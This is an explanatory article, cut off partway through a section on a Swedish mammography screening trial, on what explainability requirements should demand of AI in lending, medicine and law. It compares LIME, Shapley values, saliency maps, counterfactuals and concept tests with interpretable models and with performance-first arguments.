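# What explainability requirements should demand of AI in critical domains

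## What an explainability requirement asks for

Explainability in artificial intelligence (AI) is the degree to which people can get an understandable and usable account of how a system produced its output. Laws, regulators and professional bodies now require it of AI in medicine, credit, welfare, transport and other critical domains, meaning fields where a wrong decision can deprive a person of life, health, liberty, livelihood or access to essential services. These requirements differ in what they demand, and researchers also disagree about what explainability means. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 100 articles, describes a literature that has no agreed working definition and often uses "explainability", "interpretability" and "transparency" interchangeably.

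A woman applies to a bank for a loan. Software estimates how likely she is to default from her income, debts and payment history, and the bank refuses because the estimate is above its limit. A hospital runs a man's chest X-ray through a deep neural network, a kind of model that engineers train on examples instead of programming with rules, and the network flags probable pneumonia. If someone asks for an explanation of the refusal or the flag, what counts as an answer depends on who is asking and what they have to do next.

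### Who is asking

| Who asks | About the refused loan | About the flagged X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Which inputs drive the model's errors, and would better data reduce them? | Does the output depend on signs of disease, or on marks left by one hospital's scanner? |
| Loan officer or doctor | Does the score already reflect what I know about this applicant? | What in the image led to the flag, and should I act on it? |
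| Applicant or patient | Why did the bank refuse me, is it a mistake, and what could I change? | What part did the software play in my diagnosis? |
| Auditor | Can I reconstruct this refusal, and did the bank treat similar applicants alike? | What was the output, and what did the doctor do with it? |
| Regulator | Does the lender's use of the model comply with the law? | Is the system safe enough across hospitals and patient groups? |

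*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) argues that anyone asking whether a machine learning system is interpretable should also ask to whom. It divides the people around a system into six roles, which make finer distinctions than job titles do. In the loan case, the clerk who talks to the applicant is an "operator", who passes on an output, while the senior staff who set the lending policy are the "executors", who make the decision. Past borrowers whose records went into the training data also have a role, though they may not know it. In the medical case, the researchers could not agree on who the executor was, because the doctor chooses among the options and is professionally responsible for the choice, but the patient has the final say on treatment.

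These people's interests can conflict. An applicant who knows exactly how the score works may be able to game it, as Tomsett and colleagues note, so the lender has a reason to tell her less. The problem also arises in hospitals, though less visibly. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025; XAI means explainable AI) uses the example of a clinical alert to warn that designing the explanation for the clinician, the obvious choice, can leave the patient with little or nothing. "The clinician" is also too broad a category, since a senior cardiologist and an overburdened resident differ in how much time they have and how far they trust automation.

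The applicant may want one of two things. If she accepts the refusal, she may want recourse, which is advice on what to change before she applies again. If she thinks the refusal was wrong, she needs contestability, the ability to show that a decision was wrong and have it reversed. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes recourse, which aims at a future decision, from contestability, which aims at a past one. Telling her that an extra $5,000 of income would have secured the loan may help her next time, but it helps her much less if the bank entered one of her debts twice.

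Software engineers have a compact way of writing explainability requirements. The basic requirement in *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) has three variables: G, the people who need the explanation; C, the circumstances in which they need it; and X, what needs explaining. A rule that says only "the system shall be explainable" leaves all three unspecified, so a vendor can fill them in whichever way is cheapest. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) similarly sorts the EU AI Act's explanation requirements by, among other things, who receives the explanation and what it is about.

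### Why a deep network is hard to explain

Some models need no separate explanation because a person can read and follow their calculations. These models are called inherently interpretable. Suppose the bank used a scoring table that gave two points for a missed payment in the past year, one for debts above 40 per cent of income, and one for less than two years in the current job, and the bank refused applicants with three points or more. The applicant, the clerk and the auditor could all work out the score.

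A deep network offers nothing comparable to read. The X-ray enters it as a grid of brightness values, about 50,000 of them for a small image. Each unit in the network multiplies its inputs by learned numbers, the weights, and adds up the results. A typical unit computes

max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and b is one more learned number. The outputs of one layer of units become the inputs of the next, often through dozens of layers, until a single number comes out at the end: the estimated probability of pneumonia.

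The weights start out random, and a training program, not a person, adjusts them over thousands of labelled X-rays, each time in the direction that slightly reduces the error. An image network may have millions of weights, and a large language model many billions. None of them is a rule, and no single weight need stand for "cloudy patch in the lower left lung". If the network represents that idea at all, it may do so across many weights that it also uses in other calculations.

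Disclosure alone does not solve this. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes black boxes that are too complicated for any human to comprehend from those that a company keeps secret. A deep network is still too complicated even when the hospital has every file. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, consider the extreme case of full disclosure. One could print out every weight, along with the value every unit produced for this X-ray. The printout would be a perfectly accurate account of the computation, but it would be useless for any realistic problem.

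So developers turn to post-hoc explanations, in which a separate procedure accounts for a trained model's output. Feature attribution, a common type, assigns each input a share of the output, usually shown as a heat map when the input is an image. Another common type, the counterfactual explanation, states what change in the inputs would have changed the decision. Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour as a whole ("across all applicants, missed payments count for more than job tenure"), while a local one covers a single output ("your missed payment in March put you over the limit"). Regulators will often need global explanations, while applicants will often need local ones.

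Post-hoc explanations also vary in faithfulness, the degree to which they match what the model actually computed. An explanation can track a model's outputs closely and still be unfaithful. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history but not race. Race correlates with both inputs in the data, so a second, simpler model built on race could reproduce the predictions fairly well. It would "explain" a defendant's score by race, which played no direct part in the original calculation.

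A faithful explanation is not necessarily informative. *Why Is the Current XAI Not Meeting the Expectations?*, an opinion article in *Communications of the ACM*, describes a case that Ghassemi and colleagues published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021. A heat map for a pneumonia result covered a large part of one quadrant of a lung. A doctor could see where the important pixels were but could not tell whether the result came from cloudiness in the air spaces, the outline of the heart, or a texture left by the imaging process.

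### Explaining a decision and justifying it

If the bank with the scoring table tells the applicant everything, she learns that she got two points for a missed payment and one for her debts, and that three points means refusal. She can follow every step and still ask why one missed payment should count twice as much as a heavy debt. More detail about the calculation will not answer her, because she is asking the bank to justify the decision.

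Explaining a model, explaining a decision and justifying a decision are separate tasks. Explaining a model means describing how it turns inputs into outputs in general. Explaining a decision means saying how a particular outcome came about, including anything the loan officer or doctor added to the model's output or ignored in it. Justifying a decision means giving reasons that make it acceptable, for instance that the rule is lawful and there is good evidence for it. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, finds the same distinction in legal scholarship, where Cobbe, writing on English law, separates how a public body reached a decision from why, and warns that the body may have composed the "why" afterwards.

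*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) applies the distinction to credit scoring and argues that technical details do not give a refused applicant knowledge she can act on, and that lenders owe her a justification instead. Such a justification may be hard to specify because, as *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) observes, the decision-maker and the person subject to the decision may disagree about what would be useful. Huang and Grote use "justification" more broadly, to mean the case for deploying a model at all, and they hold developers and institutions responsible for making it. A bank could make that case in full, with excellent test results and a fair policy, and still refuse an applicant because of a wrong figure.

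The gap between explaining and justifying is older than deep learning. MYCIN, a program from the 1970s that advised doctors on infections, worked from several hundred rules that its builders had obtained from medical experts. According to one of them, a doctor should not prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an article from 1983, pointed out that the program could display this rule but contained no trace of the reason for it, which is that the drug settles in developing bone and blackens the permanent teeth. Here was a system in which every step was readable and the justification was missing all the same. (Physicians did not always do better. Clancey reports that, when pressed to justify rules they believed and followed, they very often could not.)

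### From expert systems to legal demands

MYCIN was an expert system, a program that draws conclusions from rules collected from specialists. Whenever it asked the doctor a question, the doctor could type WHY. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how the program then displayed its current goal and the rule that needed the missing fact, separating the conditions already established from those still open. Typing HOW displayed the grounds for an earlier conclusion, which were sometimes just "You said so", with the number of the question the doctor had answered. These explanations were almost guaranteed to be faithful, because the text was an English translation of the rule in use.

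Models trained on data replaced expert systems, which proved too brittle for complex real problems. The newer models performed far better but were opaque, according to Gunning and Aha in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, started a four-year programme on this problem in May 2017. Eleven teams built systems and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. Some teams altered deep networks to learn more explainable features, some trained interpretable models instead, and others fitted an approximate, readable model to a black box by experimenting with its inputs and outputs. About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies, according to Turek's 2021 presentation *Explainable AI (XAI)*.

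It was a large effort, and Gunning and Aha say it was aimed at end users who depend on a system's output, such as intelligence analysts or operators of autonomous vehicles. Turek's chart of audiences adds developers, policymakers and regulators. Neither source lists the loan applicant as a separate audience.

The European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016. In *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, Goodman and Flaxman (2016) argued that it would effectively let people demand an explanation of an algorithmic decision about them. Wachter and colleagues (2017) replied in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* that the GDPR contains no legally binding right of that kind, and proposed counterfactual explanations that organisations could offer anyway.

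Official demands multiplied during that argument. *Explainability in AI Policies* (Nannini, Balayn and Smith, 2023) reviewed policy documents and standards from the EU, the US and the UK. Its strikingly basic recommendations were that regulators should consider what an explanation is, whether it is feasible, whether anyone can use it, and who is accountable for providing it. In 2024, the EU's AI Act introduced a right to explanation for people affected by certain decisions based on high-risk systems.

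### Three views and four questions

The Communications of the ACM article describes a puzzle that Cassie Kozyrkov, then chief decision scientist at Google, put to a conference audience in 2018. She asked them to choose between two spaceships, one that has never flown but has exact equations for how it works, and one that has flown successfully for years though nobody knows how. Much of the dispute over explainability requirements is about whether to trust a system because people understand how it works or because it has performed well. The rest is about whether people should also examine the organizations that run it.

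The model-centred view is that explainability is a property of the model or of a method applied to it, so a requirement should specify an interpretable model or an adequate post-hoc explanation. Rudin defends a strict version, arguing that high-stakes decisions should be made with inherently interpretable models and that explanations of black boxes are no substitute.

Supporters of the performance-first view would replace explanations of the model with rigorous testing of outcomes. Their central argument, which Huang and Grote set out, is that a track record under the right conditions can show that a model is reliable even if no one understands how it works.

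On the socio-technical view, explainability is a property of the model, users, institutions and procedures together. A heat map helps a patient only if a doctor can interpret it and someone at the hospital has the authority to correct mistakes.

These views differ largely over four questions that evidence can address. Are technical explanations accurate about what the model computed? Do they help professionals, in particular by making them less likely to accept an AI system's output when it is wrong (over-reliance, or automation bias)? Do they help the people affected challenge a decision or get a better one next time? And do organisations act on them?

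Evidence could weaken each view. If post-hoc explanations turn out to be unfaithful, only Rudin's strict version of the model-centred view remains, and anyone who wants to use a deep network needs another source of assurance. If doctors who see explanations catch errors that good test results had not led them to expect, then testing alone was not enough. And if organisations collect explanations and complaints but change nothing, then explainability fails where the socio-technical view locates it.

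## The view that the model itself must be explainable

Supporters of the model-centred view want a requirement that an outsider can test. If a bank promises that experienced staff review every refusal, a regulator has to trust the bank or investigate it. If the bank must instead produce an explanation from its model by a fixed procedure, an auditor who has the model and the applicant's file can rerun the procedure and see whether it gives the same explanation. The auditor can also check the explanation's content in seconds. If it attributes the refusal to the applicant's debts, changing only the debts in the file should change the score.

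Explanations can also expose faults that ordinary testing misses. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It was right on 94 per cent of the posts held back for testing. Explanations of single predictions showed that it relied on words unrelated to either subject, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism group. The test posts came from the same collection, so the test score did not reveal the fault. Rudin, who rejects post-hoc explanations for high-stakes decisions, concedes that even a post-hoc explanation would have revealed a similar fault in a network that read chest X-rays. The network had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicates the type of X-ray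 machine, not disease.

These advantages depend on conditions that a requirement would have to spell out. *X-SYS* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an auditor can repeat an explanation only if someone kept a record of the model version, data and settings that produced it. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) found 362 publications that introduce or use automatic measures of explanation quality, sorted the measures into 41 groups, and reported no consensus on which to use. When a heat map highlights something odd, a person cannot tell from the map alone whether the fault lies in the model or in the method that drew the map. A rule that "the explanation must be verified" is therefore incomplete, and what it needs to add depends on the explanation method.

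### LIME: a simple model fitted around one case

Ribeiro and colleagues' method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), needs no access to the inside of a model. It only needs to be able to run the model many times. For the flagged X-ray it would work like this:

1. Divide the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make a large number of altered copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
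3. Run the network on every copy and record the estimated probability of pneumonia.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks the more it differs from the original.
5. Fit a short linear formula that predicts the recorded probabilities from which patches were visible, using at most, say, ten patches.

The patches with the largest positive numbers in the formula are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

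Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where f is the network, z runs over the altered copies, π(z) is the weight of each copy, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complicated formulas.

The formula describes the network only near this X-ray, and the person running LIME decides how wide that neighbourhood is. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two further limits. No list of patches can explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tone runs through every patch. And no short linear formula will fit a model whose behaviour is highly irregular even close to the case. They add that anyone running LIME can measure how poorly the formula fits the model on the altered copies and show the result to the user. It would be reasonable to require that figure with every explanation.

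### Shapley values: dividing a score among the inputs

Game theorists use the Shapley value to divide a shared cost fairly among several players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applies it to models under the name SHAP, treating the inputs as the players and the model's output as the amount to divide.

Suppose a credit model uses only income and debt to give applicants a score between 0 and 1, where higher is better. The bank picks a reference customer to compare the applicant with, and runs the model on all four combinations of their incomes and debts.

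| Income | Debt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Reference customer's | Reference customer's | 0.50 |
| Applicant's | Reference customer's | 0.40 |
| Reference customer's | Applicant's | 0.45 |
| Applicant's | Applicant's | 0.20 |

The gap to explain is 0.20 − 0.50 = −0.30. How much of it belongs to income depends on the order in which the bank swaps the figures in. If income goes first, the score falls from 0.50 to 0.40, a change of −0.10. If debt has already gone in, swapping the income takes the score from 0.45 to 0.20, a change of −0.25. The Shapley value is the average over the two orders:

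Income: (−0.10 − 0.25) / 2 = −0.175

Debt: (−0.05 − 0.20) / 2 = −0.125

The two add up to −0.30, as they always must. For any number of inputs, the formula for input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of inputs, S runs over every set of inputs that leaves out i, and v(S) is the score when only the inputs in S take the applicant's values. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

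The two Shapley values do not show how her income and debts interact. Her income alone lowers her score by 0.10 and her debts alone by 0.05, which together make up half of the gap. The other half arises only because she has both, and the Shapley value splits it evenly between them. She also cannot infer from the −0.175 for income how much a better income would raise her score. With the reference customer's income and her own debts, she would score 0.45, a gain of 0.25.

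Lundberg and Lee proved that, for a given definition of a missing input, only one way of dividing the score among the inputs has three properties: the shares add up to the output, a missing input gets nothing, and an input's share never falls when the model changes to rely on it at least as much as before. This uniqueness is a large part of the method's appeal to people who write requirements, since it appears to leave no room for discretion. Calculating the shares exactly takes a lot of computation, because even twenty inputs have over a million combinations. Software therefore usually estimates them by sampling orderings or by a weighted regression much like LIME's.

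Choosing values for the missing inputs brings discretion back in. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that tabular data rarely contain a neutral reference point, and that the choice of reference point can fundamentally shift the attribution. The four scores above show this. If the reference customer earns what the applicant earns, that customer scores 0.40, and the whole gap of −0.20 is attributed to debt. If the reference customer instead has the applicant's debts, the whole gap of −0.25 is attributed to income. Both calculations are correct, so the bank could give her either answer.

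Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, go further, calling the uniqueness result meaningless in practice because so many versions of the method are in use. The calculation above follows the version they favour, which fills in missing inputs from one reference case. Lundberg and Lee's definition instead averages the model's output over people who share the applicant's known values. In a diabetes model that did not use seven of its ten inputs, Sundararajan and Najmi found that the averaging version gave those seven a share of the prediction, while the reference version gave them zero. A lender whose model does not use sex could receive a report in which sex seems to matter. A rule that requires Shapley values needs to name the version and the reference case.

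### Saliency maps and Grad-CAM

If a model simply multiplied each pixel by a weight and added up the results, the size of each weight would show how much that pixel counted. Deep networks are more complicated, but for images close to any given one, a network behaves roughly like such a model. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used this in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* to make saliency maps. For each pixel, they computed the slope of the class score, meaning how fast the score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter or darker. The map is brightest where the slope is steepest. One backward pass through the network gives all the slopes, so making the map takes very little computation.

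Maps made pixel by pixel tend to be noisy. Grad-CAM, a widely used alternative, works on a late layer of the network, where the image has become a stack of coarse grids, each recording where the network responded to one learned pattern. *Introduction to Computer Vision*, a 2026 textbook, describes how the software computes the slope of the score for each grid and averages it into a single weight. The software then adds up the grids using those weights, keeps only the positive part, and enlarges the result to fit over the X-ray.

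A slope measures only the effect of a small change, and a doctor usually wants to know more than that. If a shadow has already pushed the pneumonia score close to its maximum, slight changes to the shadow will hardly affect the score, and the saliency map may be dark over the shadow.

### Counterfactual search

A counterfactual explanation starts from the decision the person wanted. If the bank in the Shapley example lends at scores of 0.43 and above, it can tell the applicant that she would have got the loan with the reference customer's income (0.45) but not with that customer's debts (0.40). Anyone with access to the model can confirm both statements by running it once with each change.

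With more inputs, a program has to search for an altered applicant who reaches the target score while differing as little as possible from the real one. The difficulty lies in "as little as possible". *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* demonstrates this with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. When the program measured distance by adding up squared differences, it concluded that an average prediction would take a grade average of 8.4, far outside the normal range. Grades run over a much smaller range than exam scores, so a big change in grades looked small. The researchers then switched to

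d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ is a measure of how widely input k typically varies. This distance also favours changing few inputs. The program now left the student's grades alone and raised the exam score to 34.9.

For the two Black students among the five examples, the program changed race as well. According to the resulting text, one of them would have received an average prediction if the exam score had been 33.5 "and you were 'white'". The student cannot use this as advice, but it is very clear evidence of discrimination, and the method that produced it does not need to examine the network's internal workings.

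The search treats inputs as independent, so it may propose a higher income with no change of job. The article defends this by arguing that one use of a counterfactual is to help people find errors in their data, which tend to occur independently. It also recommends giving people several counterfactuals, chosen partly by what they can change.

### Testing for a named concept

Heat maps locate evidence without naming it. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, developed a method called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) that measures whether a network's output depends on a concept of the user's choosing. A radiologist might want to know whether the pneumonia network responds to cloudiness in the air spaces. She collects example images of it (around 30 were enough in some of the experiments) and a set of random images. The software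 runs both sets through the network and records the values at one layer. It finds the boundary that best separates the two sets, and the direction at right angles to that boundary, v, stands for "cloudier". For each pneumonia X-ray x, the software then computes

∇h(f(x)) · v

where f(x) is the list of values at that layer and h turns them into the pneumonia score. The result is positive if a small step towards "cloudier" would raise the score. The TCAV score is the fraction of pneumonia X-rays for which it is positive.

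Any set of images, even a random one, will produce some direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random images, and accept a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. The radiologist could run the same test on the markings of a particular scanner to check whether the network has learned the hospital's equipment instead of the disease. But TCAV only tests concepts that somebody thought of. Its score also measures how often a concept raises the output, not by how much, so a concept that raises it slightly on every X-ray would score 1, the maximum.

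### Rudin's case against separate explanations

Rudin wants explanations that people can check, so she does not want a second procedure to produce them. She argues that if an explanation matched the model in every case, the bank could use the explanation instead of the model. Any separate explanation must therefore be wrong about the model in some cases. If it agrees with the model in 90 per cent of cases, it is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and the applicant cannot tell whether hers is one of them.

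This argument is strongest against methods like LIME, which put a simpler model in place of the real one. It is much weaker against counterfactuals, because a statement like "With this income you would have scored 0.45" is true of the model, even if it reveals little about it. Rudin objects to counterfactuals for a different reason, which is that they do not help people combine a score with facts outside the database. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of rearrest. COMPAS does not take into account how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to consider that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many do not know the tool leaves it out. They would see the omission if the model were readable.

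She also points to clerical errors. COMPAS requires more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If typists get one entry in a hundred wrong, more than half of the questionnaires will contain a mistake (about 73 per cent if the errors are independent). People can recalculate a five-entry score by hand, but when a score has 130 entries and a secret formula, a mistake may stay in the file for years. Attaching an explanation to the model only means that people have to debug the explanation too.

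### Whether readable models are less accurate

Rudin calls it a myth that models must sacrifice interpretability for accuracy. Her evidence is strongest for tabular data, where each column already means something, such as age or number of missed payments. Many researchers accept the trade-off, and Lundberg and Lee start from the premise that complex models often perform best on large modern datasets.

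The most direct test came from a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO. The organisers told entrants to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models did just as well as black boxes on these data, and that one interpretable model, which adds up separate contributions from the inputs, won a prize. In an earlier project on electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms she tried differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped much more than switching algorithms, because it led the team to errors in the data and to false assumptions about where the data came from.

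Her best-known comparison sets COMPAS against three rules that a program called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida. The rules predict rearrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors. They are about as accurate as COMPAS. CORELS finds such lists by minimising

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

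so that with λ = 0.01 an extra rule has to reduce errors by at least one percentage point to earn its place. It is a striking result, but it tells us little about deep learning. COMPAS is not a neural network. Experts designed it, and Rudin herself writes that it would count as interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison shows that courts gained no accuracy from a secret questionnaire.

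Rudin argues that simple models do well because a finite dataset usually allows many different models to perform almost equally well. She calls these models the Rashomon set. If the set is large, it probably contains at least one model simple enough for people to understand. She presents this as a reason to expect such models, but the only way to find out whether one exists for a given dataset is to search for it. The search can be computationally hard, and it requires experts in the field who know which inputs make sense.

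Images are a harder case because a short list of pixels explains nothing. Rudin proposes using a prototype network, a deep network that compares parts of a new image with parts of training images it has learned to treat as typical. To identify a sparrow, it might match the head, throat and feathers with stored examples, then add up the weighted similarities to get a score for each species. These comparisons are the network's actual calculation. According to Rudin, such networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on, though harder to train.

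Another interpretable design, the concept bottleneck, makes a network estimate features that people have named, such as fluid around the lung, and then calculates the diagnosis from those estimates alone. A doctor who disagrees about the fluid can correct that estimate and see how the diagnosis changes. Developers need training images labeled for every such feature, and ordinary diagnostic labels do not include them.

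In both designs, only the last steps are readable. A doctor can see that the network found this patch of lung similar to a confirmed case of pneumonia, but an ordinary deep network computed the similarity, which may rest on cloudiness or on the texture of the image. These designs reveal much more than a heat map but much less than a scoring table, so a law that accepted both them and scoring tables as "interpretable" would allow very different levels of explanation.

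For text, the choice Rudin describes may no longer exist. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, agrees with her about post-hoc methods but argues that large language models are now part of the infrastructure of public administration and healthcare, and that decision trees cannot replace them. He proposes confining the language model to reading and writing. In a benefits office, it would extract facts such as employment status, income and residency from a claimant's documents. A Bayesian network, a diagram of explicit probabilities drawn up by domain experts, would then do the reasoning, and the claimant could dispute any step. Leonelli presents this as a concept, without testing its accuracy, and identifies the conversion of text into variables as the most uncertain part. The network would flag an extracted income that conflicted with the other facts, but if the language model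 misread the income in a plausible way, the network could still produce a wrong result from sound reasoning.

The evidence therefore supports a stricter rule for the bank than for the hospital. Rudin suggests two possible rules. The first would bar organisations from deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. The second, which she considers weaker, would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. The stronger rule looks reasonable for lending on tabular data. The weaker rule has an advantage for imaging, because nobody has to settle the general dispute before applying it. The hospital would see what the black box gained on its particular task and could decide whether the gain was worth having.

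### Which methods fit the EU AI Act

*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, published in April 2026, tries to use the Act's text to choose between explanation methods. It covers ten post-hoc methods that work on any type of model and appear in at least ten of 30 recent surveys. A legal expert on the team sorted the Act's provisions by audience and subject and recorded when each explanation is due. The team then marked properties of explanations as mandatory (weighted 1), preferable (0.75), partly required (0.5) or not required (0).

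| Provision | What needs explaining | Mandatory properties | Best overall scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 86: explanations for affected people | A single output, afterwards | Includes all the inputs that mattered and no others; stable; short | SHAP 0.80, Anchors 0.68, RuleSHAP 0.67 |
| Articles 13–14: instructions for use and human oversight | Single outputs and the whole model, before and after use | Misses no input that mattered; stable; hard to manipulate | SHAP 0.84, RuleSHAP 0.70, partial dependence plots 0.65 |
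| Article 11 and Annex IV: technical documentation | The whole model, beforehand | Includes all the inputs that mattered and no others; complete; stable; hard to manipulate; detailed | SHAP 0.76, RuleSHAP 0.73, partial dependence plots 0.70 |

Anchors produces a short if-then rule that nearly always gives the same output in similar cases. RuleSHAP extracts a set of rules using SHAP values, and a partial dependence plot shows how the average output changes as one input varies. The researchers rated every method from 1 to 5 on each property. They averaged the ratings within three categories (faithfulness, robustness and complexity) and then averaged the categories that the provision requires. Under Article 86, SHAP scores 1.0 for faithfulness, 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for complexity (where briefer explanations score higher), an average of 0.80. LIME averages 0.40, the lowest of the nine methods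 eligible under that article.

The team coded stability as mandatory under Article 86, but the averaging lets Anchors come second with the lowest possible stability rating because its rules are so short. If the law does make stability mandatory, short rules should not make up for the lack of it. The places below SHAP are also very close. By the formula, CEM and DiCE, two methods that look for small changes to the input, tie with RuleSHAP for third.

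The ratings are judgements. ChatGPT drafted them, and the researchers then revised each one against the literature. They checked that the rankings held when the legal weights moved by up to 0.2, but they did not vary the ratings in that check. SHAP's lead rests on top marks for including all the inputs that matter and no others. The study gives those marks only to exact values, not to the estimates that most software produces. Sundararajan and Najmi's diabetes model is a reason to doubt the marks even for exact values, since one version of the method gave credit to inputs that the model ignored. A bank that chose SHAP because of this ranking would still have to decide which version to use and whom to compare each person with.

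The study leaves out saliency maps and concept tests, which need access to the inside of a network, and also models that are inherently interpretable. A bank that replaced its network with a short scoring table would not appear in the ranking, although the table would explain every applicant's score completely and exactly, and in the same way each time she asked.

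## The view that tested performance matters more than explanation

An organisation that uses a scoring table can fully explain every refusal and still refuse the wrong people. Supporters of the performance-first view want regulators to ask how often a system is right and for which groups, and whether people are better off when an organisation uses it.

Supporters of this view have made their case most fully in medicine. In *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, Freyer, Groß and Lipprandt (2024) reviewed 44 papers on the ethics of clinical decision software. Twenty-seven rejected a general requirement of explainability, some only for certain contexts, and 17 supported one.

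### The comparison with drugs

The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known argument for this view in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. London argued that if good evidence that a drug works is enough to justify using it, the same should be true of software. In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (2023), Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard disagree with his conclusion but call this a powerful argument against banning opaque systems altogether.

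London also pointed out that explanations have misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false.

His moral point is that patients pay for lost accuracy. If a hospital picks a readable system that misses more disease, some people go untreated. Unless other benefits make up for that risk, he wrote, a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice". Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, add a mathematical version. Let M be all the models that could do a task, E the explainable ones among them, and A(m) the accuracy of model m. Then

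max A(m) over E ≤ max A(m) over M

because the best model in a part of a set cannot beat the best in the whole. This is true, but the two sides may be equal, and the inequality does not tell a developer with limited data which model they will actually find. In the FICO credit competition, the interpretable models gave up nothing. The cost of an explainability requirement has to be measured task by task.

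*The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) describes London's position as a consistency argument that AI should meet the same standard of evidence as other medical interventions. London wanted regulators to limit each system to the specific tasks it had passed tests on, much as they approve a drug for named conditions. He also wanted trials against current care, followed by regular audits. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) summarises a 2021 account by Durán and Jongsma, who support the same view but also require the system's logic to fit expert knowledge. A program that rated criminality from photographs of faces would therefore fail, however well it scored. Krishnan, another supporter, argued in 2020 that auditors can detect discrimination by comparing outcomes across groups, without an explanation of the model.

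Critics reply that lithium is less of a black box than it seems. A doctor who prescribes it knows which facts about the patient she has weighed, and she can decide against the drug if the patient's age or ethnicity was rare in the trials. Blackman and Veerapen answer that she can do the same check with AI if the developer publishes who was in the training data. That check works for age and ethnicity, which appear in the patient's record, but less well for things nobody thought to list, such as the word "portable" on an X-ray.

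### False reassurance about one patient

London argued that doctors can do without explanations. In 2021 Ghassemi and colleagues, who published the case of the uninformative pneumonia heat map, argued that current methods cannot supply the explanations doctors want anyway. *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry* endorses their point that post-hoc explanations do not give clinicians the reasons behind an individual patient's prediction. When a heat map doesn't show the reason for a prediction, the doctor supplies one herself and may become more confident than she should be.

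Babic and colleagues made a similar argument in *Science* that year, calling the result "ersatz understanding", according to Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, also warns that people use post-hoc explanations to restore confidence when a model processes unfamiliar data, and that these explanations can themselves add uncertainty.

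Ghassemi and colleagues concluded that hospitals should rely on thorough validation instead, including tests on data from other sources. Those tests are essential. The newsgroup classifier did well on posts from its own collection, but a test on posts from another source might have revealed its fault. The argument about false reassurance also does not apply to scoring tables or checkable counterfactuals.

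### A randomised trial in breast screening

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the kind of test that supporters of this view have in mind. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden to AI-supported or control screening, and later excluded 19 from the analysis. This left 53,043 women in the AI group and 52,872 in the control group, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

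In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard practice. In the other group, an AI system decided whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and helped them detect cancers. The system was Transpara, version 1.7.0 (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*).

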